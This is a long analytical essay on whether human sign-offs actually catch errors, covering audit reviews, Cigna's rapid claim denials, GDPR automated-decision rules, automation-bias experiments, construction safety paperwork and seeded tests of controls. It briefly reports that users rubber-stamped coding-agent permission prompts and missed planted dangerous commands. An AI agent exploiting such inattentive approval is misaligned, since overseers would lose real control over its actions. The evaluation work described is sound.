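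Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to get an AI review of their changes and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to review them. That could free reviewers for the questions that need a person, but a company would still need to know whether they use the time to read more carefully. To find out, it could send a random tenth of the changes approved without comment to a second reviewer, give that reviewer time to read them thoroughly, and count the serious defects the first reviewer missed.

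## When a signature counts as a review: auditing and data-protection law

A software company can send a sample of its approvals to a second reviewer. But an auditor, regulator or judge usually arrives after the decision and finds a signature, a date and sometimes a record of how long the reviewer took. Auditors have detailed guidance on how to tell whether someone thought about what they signed. The same question arises under European data-protection law, for people who approve a computer's decisions, and in a US lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds.

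### What auditors want besides a signature

In the United States, auditors of larger public companies check both the accounts and the controls that keep errors out of them. Many of these controls are *management reviews*. For example, a manager compares a branch's spending with its budget each month and looks into any large difference.

An auditor has to test both the design of such a review and its operation. The design is sound if the review would catch a serious error when a competent person with enough authority carried it out as written. A review that compares only company-wide totals may be badly designed even if the manager does it faithfully. The review operates effectively if such a person actually carries it out as written, so even a well-designed review achieves nothing in the months when the manager signs without looking.

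The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, found so many weak tests of controls that its staff issued a practice alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013). The alert explains what the existing standards require and sets no new rules. It warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

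The auditor examines how large a difference must be before the manager investigates it. Suppose an error of $1 million would be serious for a company with four branches, and each branch investigates only differences above $500,000. Every branch could then overstate its profit by $400,000, for a total error of $1.6 million, and reviewers who followed the procedure perfectly would not have to question any of it.

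The auditor also tests the data. Managers usually work from a computer-generated report, and if the query behind it leaves out some transactions, even a careful reader won't find them. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that had tested a review without testing the logic of the query that produced the report.

Then, for selected months, the auditor obtains the information the manager used, repeats the analysis and compares the resulting list of differences that needed investigation with the manager's list. To see whether the manager followed up, the auditor checks what the manager concluded about each difference and whether anyone corrected the accounts. In the PCAOB's example of a company with four branches, the auditor also observes some of the meetings where branch managers explain the differences to the chief financial officer, or reads summaries of those meetings.

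An auditor learns more by repeating the analysis than by counting how often the manager objects, because repeating it produces an independent list of what the manager should have caught. If the auditor finds ten differences above the threshold and the manager investigated four of them, the review's sensitivity in those months was about 40%.

Under the standards, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts can't conclude from this that the controls work, and must test them directly. Test results also go out of date. In one audit that the PCAOB criticised, the team had tested controls six months before the end of the year and then only asked whether anything had changed. Asking can be enough for a simple, low-risk control that the auditor tested shortly before the year ended, but not for one that depends on somebody's judgement.

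### Approving access rights in bulk

Companies use a similar review for computer access. Every few months, a manager receives a list of her staff's access rights, such as permission to change a supplier's bank details, and confirms that each person still needs them. The review exists because people keep old permissions when they change jobs, and someone who can both create a supplier and pay it can steal money. When the list is long, a manager may be tempted to select everything and click "approve".

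The PCAOB wrote its alert about financial reviews, but an auditor can ask much the same questions about an access review:

- Does the list include every account, including those of contractors and those that programs use?
- What would make the manager remove a right, and does the list describe each right in words she understands?
- Does she know what each person's job now requires, and can she refuse a senior colleague?
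- When she removed a right, did the computer system really withdraw it?

Personnel records can show which access rights a reviewer should have removed. Suppose a manager reviews 400 rights in five minutes, or 0.75 seconds each, and removes three. The company's transfer records show that 30 of the 400, including those three, belonged to jobs that people had left. Her review therefore caught 10% of the outdated rights. If only those three had been outdated, she would have caught them all, although her speed would still suggest that she had help.

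A company that gets the 10% result could stop sending the long list and remove old rights automatically when somebody changes jobs. Managers would then review only the exceptions. Whoever runs this test should not report to the person responsible for the review, since the PCAOB considers testers in that position less objective.

### Auditors who signed without testing

Auditors' signatures need checking too. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took action against the audit firm BF Borgers, whose audits and reviews were used in more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals from the partner in charge and a second reviewer, so a check that looked only for signatures would have found nothing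 missing. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and to stop practising before the SEC.

Most weak audits are less extreme. When the PCAOB inspected eight large firms in 2010, it found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In 39 of those, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* reports that in about 40% of the audits inspected in 2022, the auditor failed at least once to obtain enough evidence, up 11 percentage points in two years. The rate fell in 2024, especially at the largest firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities*.

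The 15% and 40% figures measure different failures at different groups of firms, so they don't show a long-term decline. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But these auditors had all signed their opinions, and inspectors found the deficiencies only by comparing each opinion with the work behind it.

### Cigna's 1.2-second signatures

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The refusals went through a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment billed. If it isn't, the claim goes to a *medical director*,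 a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50. According to internal records, a single doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, which is not enough time to read a medical record. This calculation doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average.

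Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and uses simple code-matching, not artificial intelligence. Cigna says refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims, that the patient has already been treated, and that a doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a corrected code. It also says a physician reviews each mismatch individually, in batches of no more than 50, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. At the reported average speed, a batch of 50 would take one minute.

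The 94% figure is not evidence against the accusation, because it covers claims that the software paid without a doctor. The hazard for a patient is a wrongful refusal, which the doctor's signature should prevent. That control fires when a doctor approves a claim that the software had marked for refusal. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna reports how often this happened.

Cigna's better argument is that the task may need no medical judgement if most mismatches are billing errors. It compares PxDx to the way the public Medicare programme handles wrongly coded bills. ProPublica replies in effect that Medicare's automatic system does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna's letters did give a medical reason. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna rejected his first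 appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid slower reviews. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. At those prices, a real review would have cost more than it saved, so the refusals made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on them.

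### Where the Cigna case stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, partly over the wording of their insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used its PxDx software. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed their claims for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

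A judge at this stage asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Drozd has not found that the doctors failed to review anything, and Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in its formal answer. One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). On October 30, those two asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

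The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a trial date of November 30, 2027, and a parallel class action in Connecticut. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If those documents record what the doctors did with each mismatch, they could show how often a doctor overruled the software, and a sample of the patients' files could show how often a doctor should have done so.

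### Why appeals don't give the error rate

The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of wrongful refusals when few patients appeal. In a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed against refusals of continued care won about 90% of the time. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" of UnitedHealth's algorithm to this allegation. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so successful appeals would have reversed only about 0.18% of all refusals. The true error rate could be anywhere from near that figure to almost 100%, depending on how many of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong.

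Private Medicare plans as a whole give a more useful lower limit. In 2023 patients appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals to authorise care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed about 10% of all their refusals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Most of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, so even a patient with a strong case might not bother to appeal.

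According to internal documents described in the same article, a UnitedHealth subsidiary set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that the algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so even if they almost always agreed with the algorithm, their agreement could not show that its predictions were good.

### When a human decision is still automated

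Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

Regulators do not accept that an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, summarises their position as requiring meaningful involvement by a person who has the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. These requirements are close to an auditor's questions about competence, authority and information. They mostly concern the design of a review,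 and a reviewer can have all three and still approve each item without examining it.

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how lenders used credit scores in practice. A person refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, about their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

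That finding is a rate of agreement, and it helped make the scoring company, rather than the lender, the legal decision-maker. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is more cautious about relying on agreement. It has advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because even careful reviewers would agree with an accurate system nearly every time.

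A more direct test would be to change the recommendation and keep the rest of the file the same. A bank could give its loan officers some practice files with falsified scores and see whether their decisions follow the score or the rest of the file. This seeded test would check whether the person or the computer decides, which is the issue under Article 22.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A delay that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 sensibly sets no minimum rate of disagreement, since a reviewer could meet a quota by overruling good recommendations.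 But it also sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that overseers must catch, so a company could satisfy the wording without learning whether its overseers catch any.

### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Several experiments have planted wrong recommendations to see whether people notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites one from the journal *Radiology* in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

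| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, which supports the legal requirement for a competent reviewer. But even the very experienced radiologists erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the drop from 82% to 46% combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. A group without suggestions would have separated the two effects. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good AI system. If they were rarer, radiologists might trust the system more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

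The EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. A simple explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, so giving reviewers one does not prove that their review is meaningful.

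A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions would correct for discrimination. Some received no recommendations, while others received them from an AI system built to reduce bias or from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Participants had the authority to overrule the system, but they tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

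The European Data Protection Supervisor, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to disagree and appropriate intentions. An inspector who checked only whether a person could overrule the computer would have passed two government systems with poor oversight. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Employment advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to validate automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

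### Ben Green's objection to human-oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people can't do reliably. A government agency can then introduce a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that a person has the final word. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line employee who approved its output rather than on the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

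Green wants the agency to show, before it introduces an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the case. Experiments like the mammogram study could supply some of the evidence. If an agency's employees caught one planted error in five, their signatures would not be enough, and the agency would have to improve the algorithm or the review.

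The EDPS shares much of this concern. It warns against using human oversight as a safety net for defective systems, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology. The system sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its suppliers relied on doctors to notice, although many had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it. But the EDPS still wants human oversight as one safeguard among several. A person can sometimes recognise an unusual case the designers never considered, and an organisation can give that person more time, training and freedom to disagree. The opinion article published by the World Economic Forum similarly proposes that rules require reviewers to demonstrate that they can overrule the system, rather than merely be present.

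Green's evidence that people make poor overseers is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt more bad algorithms. Establishing the second claim would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such a rule. An agency that wants to save money might buy the same algorithm either way, and without the rule, nobody would have to look at the result.

The Cigna case gives some support to both sides. If the former employees are right, the doctors' signatures made automatic refusals look like medical decisions, the kind of false reassurance Green describes. But the patients could challenge the practice only because their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that promise was the basis of the argument that persuaded Judge Drozd.

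## Workplace safety paperwork and trials of removing it

Before starting work, a worker on a large construction site may have to attend a safety briefing, wait for a permit and fill in a hazard card. In Queensland, Australia, researchers from Griffith University worked with a water-infrastructure programme and with Woolworths supermarkets to remove some safety paperwork. Their site observations are good evidence that one popular hazard card did not change how people worked, but their injury figures are much weaker evidence that removing paperwork is safe.

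### What counts as safety clutter

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term *safety clutter* in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. Unlike a probatively blind inspection, clutter does not have to give people false confidence, and workers often fill in forms they believe are useless.

Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three ways in which the 2018 paper says clutter arises:

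- Duplication: several activities do the same job. A contractor might assess the same risk under its own system, its client's and the local council's.
- Generalisation: a rule spreads beyond the work it suits, as when office staff have to follow the protocols for high-risk field work.
- Over-specification: a simple precaution becomes so detailed that it is a bureaucratic burden.

The 2018 paper and the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?* discuss three criteria for identifying clutter: contribution, confidence and consensus. Roughly, these are whether an activity contributes to safe work, how sure people are about that, and whether they agree with one another. Confidence and consensus are about people's opinions rather than the work itself. Those opinions can help an organisation find forms worth testing, but they can't replace testing.

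### Why clutter accumulates

In a 2019 article published by the safety-software company myosh, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then a research fellow at Griffith, argued that safety work is easier to add than to remove, and that many events prompt additions but few prompt removals. He said that all the organisations his group studied demanded strong evidence before removing an activity, but none demanded evidence before adding one. As a result, the number of activities keeps rising. Vanderbilt's competition to retire hospital alerts was unusual because it gave staff an occasion to remove them.

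After one incident, Logan City Council in Queensland promised safety workshops for staff, outside audits and a dedicated safety adviser, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Industry undertaking to boost safety for Logan City Council staff*. Any of these may be worthwhile, but a new audit or workshop needs evidence that it would have helped, beyond the fact that an accident happened.

### A classification from construction sites

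Raheemy and colleagues studied how people in construction recognise clutter. They held three focus groups, each about seven hours long, with 29 safety professionals. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 North American construction sites, following crews through whole shifts and asking 26 people what each safety activity was for and what it took to complete.

The study distinguishes *conditional clutter*, which better implementation could fix, from *pure clutter*, which would be wasteful even if done well. The labels apply to features of an activity rather than the whole activity, so a useful briefing can include a useless form.

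| Form | What goes wrong | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: excessive | The activity is too complicated, too frequent or repeated | A crew's first meeting began at 6:25, and work began at 9:25 after two more |
| Conditional: irrelevant | It involves the wrong people, time or place, or nobody uses the result | A welder had to take training unrelated to his work |
| Conditional: inaccessible | People can't reach or find the useful information | A company filed its lessons from past work in long PDFs without bookmarks |
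| Pure: invalid | It relies on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose | New workers learned about hazards that the job no longer involved |

This distinction matches the choice between repairing a control and retiring it, but it is hard to decide which kind of clutter a given item is. Raheemy and colleagues call a feature conditional if changing its implementation could plausibly reduce the waste, and defenders of almost any failing form can claim that. They advise removing the wasteful features first and then judging the value of what is left. That is a fair test of the control, but it could also keep a useless form in use through repeated redesigns.

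Raheemy and colleagues did not measure whether any activity made work safer. They based both categories on what practitioners said and on their own interpretation of it. They also chose the sites for variety, so they make no claim about how common each kind of clutter is.

### Five controls at Logan Water

Logan Water builds and renews water infrastructure in the city of Logan, with Downer as its principal contractor. In 2019 the two organisations and Griffith began studying five administrative controls. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* gives the verdicts:

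| Control | What it is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A briefing for people new to a site | Remove generic content |
| Pre-start meeting | A crew briefing before the day's work | Remove generic content |
| STAR card (Stop, Think, Act, Review) | A card on which workers list hazards and precautions before a task | Abandon |
| Permit to work | Somebody else's authorisation for a particular job | Keep, but use with caution |
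| Safe work method statement | A description of a job's steps, hazards and precautions | Simplify, and review only the important decisions |

The article gives little detail on how the researchers reached most of these verdicts, but the verdict on the cards is much better documented. In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) tested a card of this kind, generically called a "Take 5". The Logan Water Infrastructure Alliance funded the study as part of a larger project on clutter.

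The site had 30 to 40 workers on a typical day. After observing normal practice for three months, the researchers had site management run four phases: two weeks of enforced use, then optional use, a ban, and optional use again. Workers handed in about 100 cards a month before the trial and 101 a day during the enforced phase. At five minutes each, 101 cards take more than eight hours to fill in, which is about one person's working day.

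Havinga and colleagues listed the ways a card might improve safety and looked for evidence of each. A card could help someone plan a task only if they filled it in after seeing the site and before starting work. By far the most common habit was to fill in cards in advance, often several at a time, and many workers did so before they reached the site. One jokingly offered to fill in a card blind for the researcher. Sometimes one person completed the cards for a whole group, and nobody else paid attention to the contents. Workers listed some precautions they never took and left out others that they did take.

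During the project, the researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card. They saw workers change plans for other reasons, such as going back for a different tool after looking at the site, so a change caused by a card should have been noticeable too. Managers didn't systematically read the cards for new hazards either.

The researchers also counted signs of attentiveness, such as testing equipment and acting as a lookout for a colleague, and found no difference between the phases. This is weaker evidence than how workers used the cards, because the published comparison groups the counts into broad bands. Six sightings and twenty fall into the same band, so a behaviour could become three times as common without changing the result. Some of the behaviours, such as eating or joking with colleagues, also have little to do with hazards.

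### Paperwork as protection from blame

Workers did have one use for the cards, which was to protect themselves from blame. During the ban, the researcher found a crew filling them in before a risky and unfamiliar job to "cover their ass". Accident investigators do examine the cards, and workers said it was common to complete or correct one after an accident. Havinga and colleagues therefore advise organisations to stop using the cards in investigations, even if they keep the cards.

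This protective role also made the paperwork hard to remove. When a separate trial reduced written permits, site managers told workers to put more effort into their cards. Workers also wrote more on their permits and other forms when management banned the cards. So the comparison was between a site with cards and a site with somewhat fuller permits, which could hide a small benefit of the cards.

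*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) cites the card study as showing that such assessments may be clutter "when ineffectively implemented", which would make them conditional clutter. Havinga and colleagues point out that the workers had agreed to use the cards properly for two weeks, with a researcher watching, and still filled them in beforehand. They add that requiring a supervisor to approve each card before work starts would turn it into a permit. For experienced crews, this is a strong answer to supporters of the cards who might say that the workers misused them and that better implementation would help. The study was too short, and had too few novices, to show whether a different card could teach beginners to recognise hazards.

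Workers complete a card about their own task, whereas a permit lets somebody else authorise the work or coordinate it with other jobs. For example, a permit can ensure that the person running the pumps knows before someone climbs into a tank. The Australian Water Association doesn't explain why Logan Water kept its permits, but this is the most plausible reason. Even a permit that never changes the worker's plan could prevent an accident by changing what somebody else does.

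### What the savings leave out

An earlier stage of the Logan project looked at routine renewal work. The Australian Water Association reports estimated savings of 20% on site supervision and 5% on total construction costs. The association's *'It's not the paper that keeps us safe'* (2020) appears to describe the same stage. In it, a Downer manager puts the savings at 14% of the project's cost during the trial and 9% later. He also says safety behaviour and outcomes did not get worse, and that Griffith verified this independently. However, Griffith was a research partner, so verification by an outside group would carry more weight.

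Contractors in this "decluttered" mode kept their own safety systems but no longer worked under Logan Water's and Downer's as well. The result therefore supports removing duplicate layers, but it is not evidence about working without procedures. Duplicates should be the safest clutter to remove because another layer remains.

### The Woolworths trial

Oberg (2017), in *The Woolworths Project*, reports a trial in 30 Queensland supermarkets, which she led as a doctoral student under Sidney Dekker, the founder of Griffith's safety laboratory. Woolworths paid for her scholarship. The trial had three groups of ten stores:

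- Control stores kept the existing system.
- "Local ownership" stores could drop every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require.
- "Ownership and engagement" stores could drop the same things, and their leaders also attended three workshops on managing safety and had help with the change.

The main change was to a monthly "safety pack" of departmental checklists, discussion activities and legal tasks such as fire evacuation. Of the 20 stores that could choose, 19 stopped using the pack's compliance paperwork.

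Oberg compared injuries in the year before the trial with injuries during it. Lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work, fell significantly in the stores that had the workshops (p = 0.03, effect size 0.86 standard deviations). She reports no such fall in the stores that only removed paperwork, so the trial doesn't show that removing paperwork reduces injuries. If the fall was real, the workshops may have caused it, alone or combined with removing paperwork.

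Oberg says the new approach probably caused the fall, though she can't prove it. She argues that extra attention from researchers can't explain it because all the stores took part in the research activities, but only one group attended workshops, so that group did get more attention. Stores in both trial groups also said that head office acted faster on their requests for repairs and equipment, and one manager asked why it had taken the trial to get things replaced. Faster repairs could reduce injuries with or without checklists.

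The statistical evidence is also weak. An effect of 0.86 standard deviations between two groups of ten stores would normally give a p-value of about 0.07. The reported 0.03 may come from a one-sided test or from comparing the workshop stores only with their own previous year. A significant fall in one group and none in another does not show that the groups differ. With three groups, there is about a 9% chance that at least one would reach 0.03 by luck. Oberg also does not say that she assigned stores at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

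Some incidents may also have gone unreported. Oberg saw no noticeable sign of this, but one manager complained about losing bonus money over an incident, and the risk of such a loss gives managers a reason to report fewer incidents.

The trial provides stronger evidence about morale. Staff in the trial groups rated their managers higher on empowering people, and staff in the workshop group felt more in control of safety. Oberg proposed moving the safety pack's legal and administrative parts into the managers' existing self-audit and keeping the discussions, rather than abolishing the pack.

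### Too few serious injuries to count

During the card ban, heavy pipes fell from a crane. The crew involved was the one seen filling in cards despite the ban. The accident is weak evidence for or against the cards, because a single accident in a short phase could easily happen by chance.

Even a whole construction programme is too small to show, by counting serious injuries, whether removing a form makes work more dangerous. People on Logan Water projects work up to 600,000 hours a year. Suppose they suffer one serious injury per million hours (an invented rate), or 0.6 a year. The chance of a year without one is e^−0.6, or 55%. If removing a form doubled the risk, the chance would still be 30%, so a year without a serious injury would be only weak evidence that the removal was safe.

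A before-and-after comparison would need about 58 serious injuries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. At this rate, the comparison would take more than 30 years with the form and the same length of time without it. By then the work, equipment and staff would all have changed. Detecting a 20% increase would take far longer.

Minor injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can use them instead, but the causes may differ. Using a company's total recordable injury rate to judge its risk of deaths and serious injuries is an example of pure clutter, according to Raheemy and colleagues. Lost-time injuries at Woolworths have a similar weakness, because a supermarket can reduce cuts and sprains without changing the risk that a forklift kills someone.

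A more practical measure is whether the important precautions are in place. Suppose inspectors find a missing guard or an open valve on 5% of jobs. Detecting a rise to 10%, at the same statistical standard, takes about 340 spot checks of jobs done with the form and 340 of jobs done without it. At ten checks a day, each set would take about seven weeks. This works only if the precaution prevents serious harm and the inspector doesn't know which crews have stopped using the form.

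### The case for keeping procedures

Shire's asymmetry is partly defensible. Removing a useful form could kill somebody, while keeping a useless one wastes time, so an organisation can reasonably ask for more evidence before removing a form than before adding one. But this doesn't justify adding forms without any evidence, since each one takes attention away from other precautions. How much harm that does is uncertain, and Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

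Workers' opinions can make a safety practice seem more or less useful than it is. In the card study, people often said that the cards were useful for somebody else, such as a novice, but not for their own current task. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect and use it to explain why people keep supporting a useless practice. It could also reflect overconfidence, since experienced people may underestimate how much they need a reminder. A worker who has never had an accident can't tell from experience whether a form prevented one. The case against the cards is convincing mainly because the researchers watched people use them.

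Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction, including two regulators and three union representatives. They note that much of the earlier research consulted only frontline workers or a single organisation, and warn that because the consequences of removing paperwork remain untested, companies could remove something protective. A union representative complained about 32-page safe work method statements and reported trouble remembering the text after three to five pages. An employers' representative said companies were adding hazard cards because workers no longer read the longer documents. Since a union representative also complained, it is harder to dismiss cutting paperwork as just a way for employers to save money.

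Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that preventing injuries is only part of the purpose of safety activities. A company may also need paperwork to satisfy a regulator or a client, and injured workers may need it to prove that nobody trained them. A form that fails as a safety check can still be a legal record. The company should then keep it as short as the law allows and stop counting it as a precaution.

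Logan Water responded by varying the paperwork with the job. New or complex projects keep the traditional system. Routine work can use a hybrid system if the contractor has a strong history, or the decluttered system if the contractor has also shown what Logan Water calls "safety maturity". This sensibly keeps the most procedures for the least familiar work. But if a strong history means few serious accidents, almost any small contractor would meet that standard.

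## How to write a kill condition

The earlier cases differ in which evidence settled the question about a control and in what became of the control afterwards.

| Control | What looked quiet or agreeable | Evidence that told more | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission prompts | Users approved 97% | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Replaced as the default |
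| Vanderbilt's hospital alerts | Staff accepted 1.5% of firings | Clinicians reviewed 84 alerts one by one | 32 kept, 42 modified, 10 retired |
| Thyroid-test reminder | Silent for patients new to the drug | It failed to appear for test patients | Repaired |
| US airport checkpoints | Missed most hidden weapons | Covert testers got through 67 times in 70 | Kept, with new training and equipment ordered |
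| Coast's ethics board | Approved a dangerous study 7–0 | The study was fictitious, and two other boards refused it | Closed |
| Surveillance court | Approved over 99% of final applications | Counts of changes, and audits of the FBI's files | Court kept, FBI reforms ordered |
| Meiklejohn's coding gate | Caught nothing that later checks would have missed | His own count of such catches | Retired |
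| Cigna's doctors | Reportedly signed refusals in 1.2 seconds | Internal records of claims and times | Still in court |
| Construction hazard card | Never seen to change a plan | Researchers watched crews at work | Project's verdict was to abandon it |

Similar approval rates led to very different results: Claude Code's prompts lost their place as the default, while the surveillance court kept its role.

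The most convincing evidence came from cases where somebody knew the right answer beforehand, such as the planted command, the fictitious study and the test patient. Watching people work was nearly as convincing for the hazard card. But the table can't show how often quiet controls are broken, because it includes only controls that somebody had a reason to investigate.

### The parts of the rule

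In this example, which uses invented numbers, a release manager at a software company signs off each new version before customers get it. The company makes about 400 releases a year, and about 1 in 100 would corrupt or expose customers' data, costing $50,000 each time. Each sign-off costs $200 in the manager's time. The sign-off has to catch 40% of dangerous releases to pay for itself, by the formula used earlier. A kill condition for the sign-off needs eight parts.

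The rule begins with the hazard, described specifically enough for a tester to build examples and for the company to notice if the danger goes away. For instance, it might say "releases that would corrupt or expose customers' data" rather than "poor quality." If the sign-off has a second purpose, such as warning support staff that a new version is coming, the rule should mention it so that nobody removes it by accident.

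The kill condition also needs a minimum number of cases before anyone draws a conclusion. If 1 release in 100 is dangerous, a manager who catches 90% of dangerous releases would reject about 0.9% of all releases, so the chance of seeing no rejections falls below 5% after about 330 releases. The company rounds this up to 400. If only 1 release in 1,000 were dangerous, it would have to wait for more than 3,000.

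The firing-rate trigger is then 400 consecutive releases without a rejection, and it only opens an inquiry. Since a control can also fire often and catch nothing important, as the gate for the drinks-ordering agent did, the rule should require a test every two years whatever the firing rate. The inquiry starts by checking whether the manager receives enough information to spot a dangerous release, since that is the easiest question to answer.

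The seeded test decides the matter. The company will plant 30 dangerous defects over six months and has fixed the pass marks in advance:

- With 7 catches or fewer, the sign-off fails. A sign-off that really caught 40% would do this badly about 4% of the time.
- With 17 or more, it passes. A sign-off that really caught 40% would do this well about 5% of the time.
- With 8 to 16, the result is unclear, and the company plants another 30.

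The second batch adds another chance of error. If the company judges it by the same marks, a sign-off exactly at break-even will fail one of the two batches about 8% of the time.

Whoever plants the defects keeps a list of them and, before the release goes out, removes any the manager missed. The test should also include ordinary releases, so the company can count how many sound ones the manager rejects.

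Each seeded defect must also be one the manager should catch with the information available. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game, played 40,000 times, in which people judged commands from coding agents. Some prompts were controversial. For example, the danger of letting an agent read a certain settings file depended on whether the user kept passwords in it, which the player couldn't know. The game's creator accepts that these prompts were ambiguous and takes them as a sign that developers are being asked to judge without the full picture. The creator may be right, but an ambiguous seed is a poor test of attention. Two people who didn't write the seeds should therefore review each one, using only what the manager will see, and agree that it deserves rejection.

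The outcome measure records what the control adds. For the sign-off, it is the number of planted defects that the manager catches and the company's automated tests miss. The company should also count approved releases that damage data.

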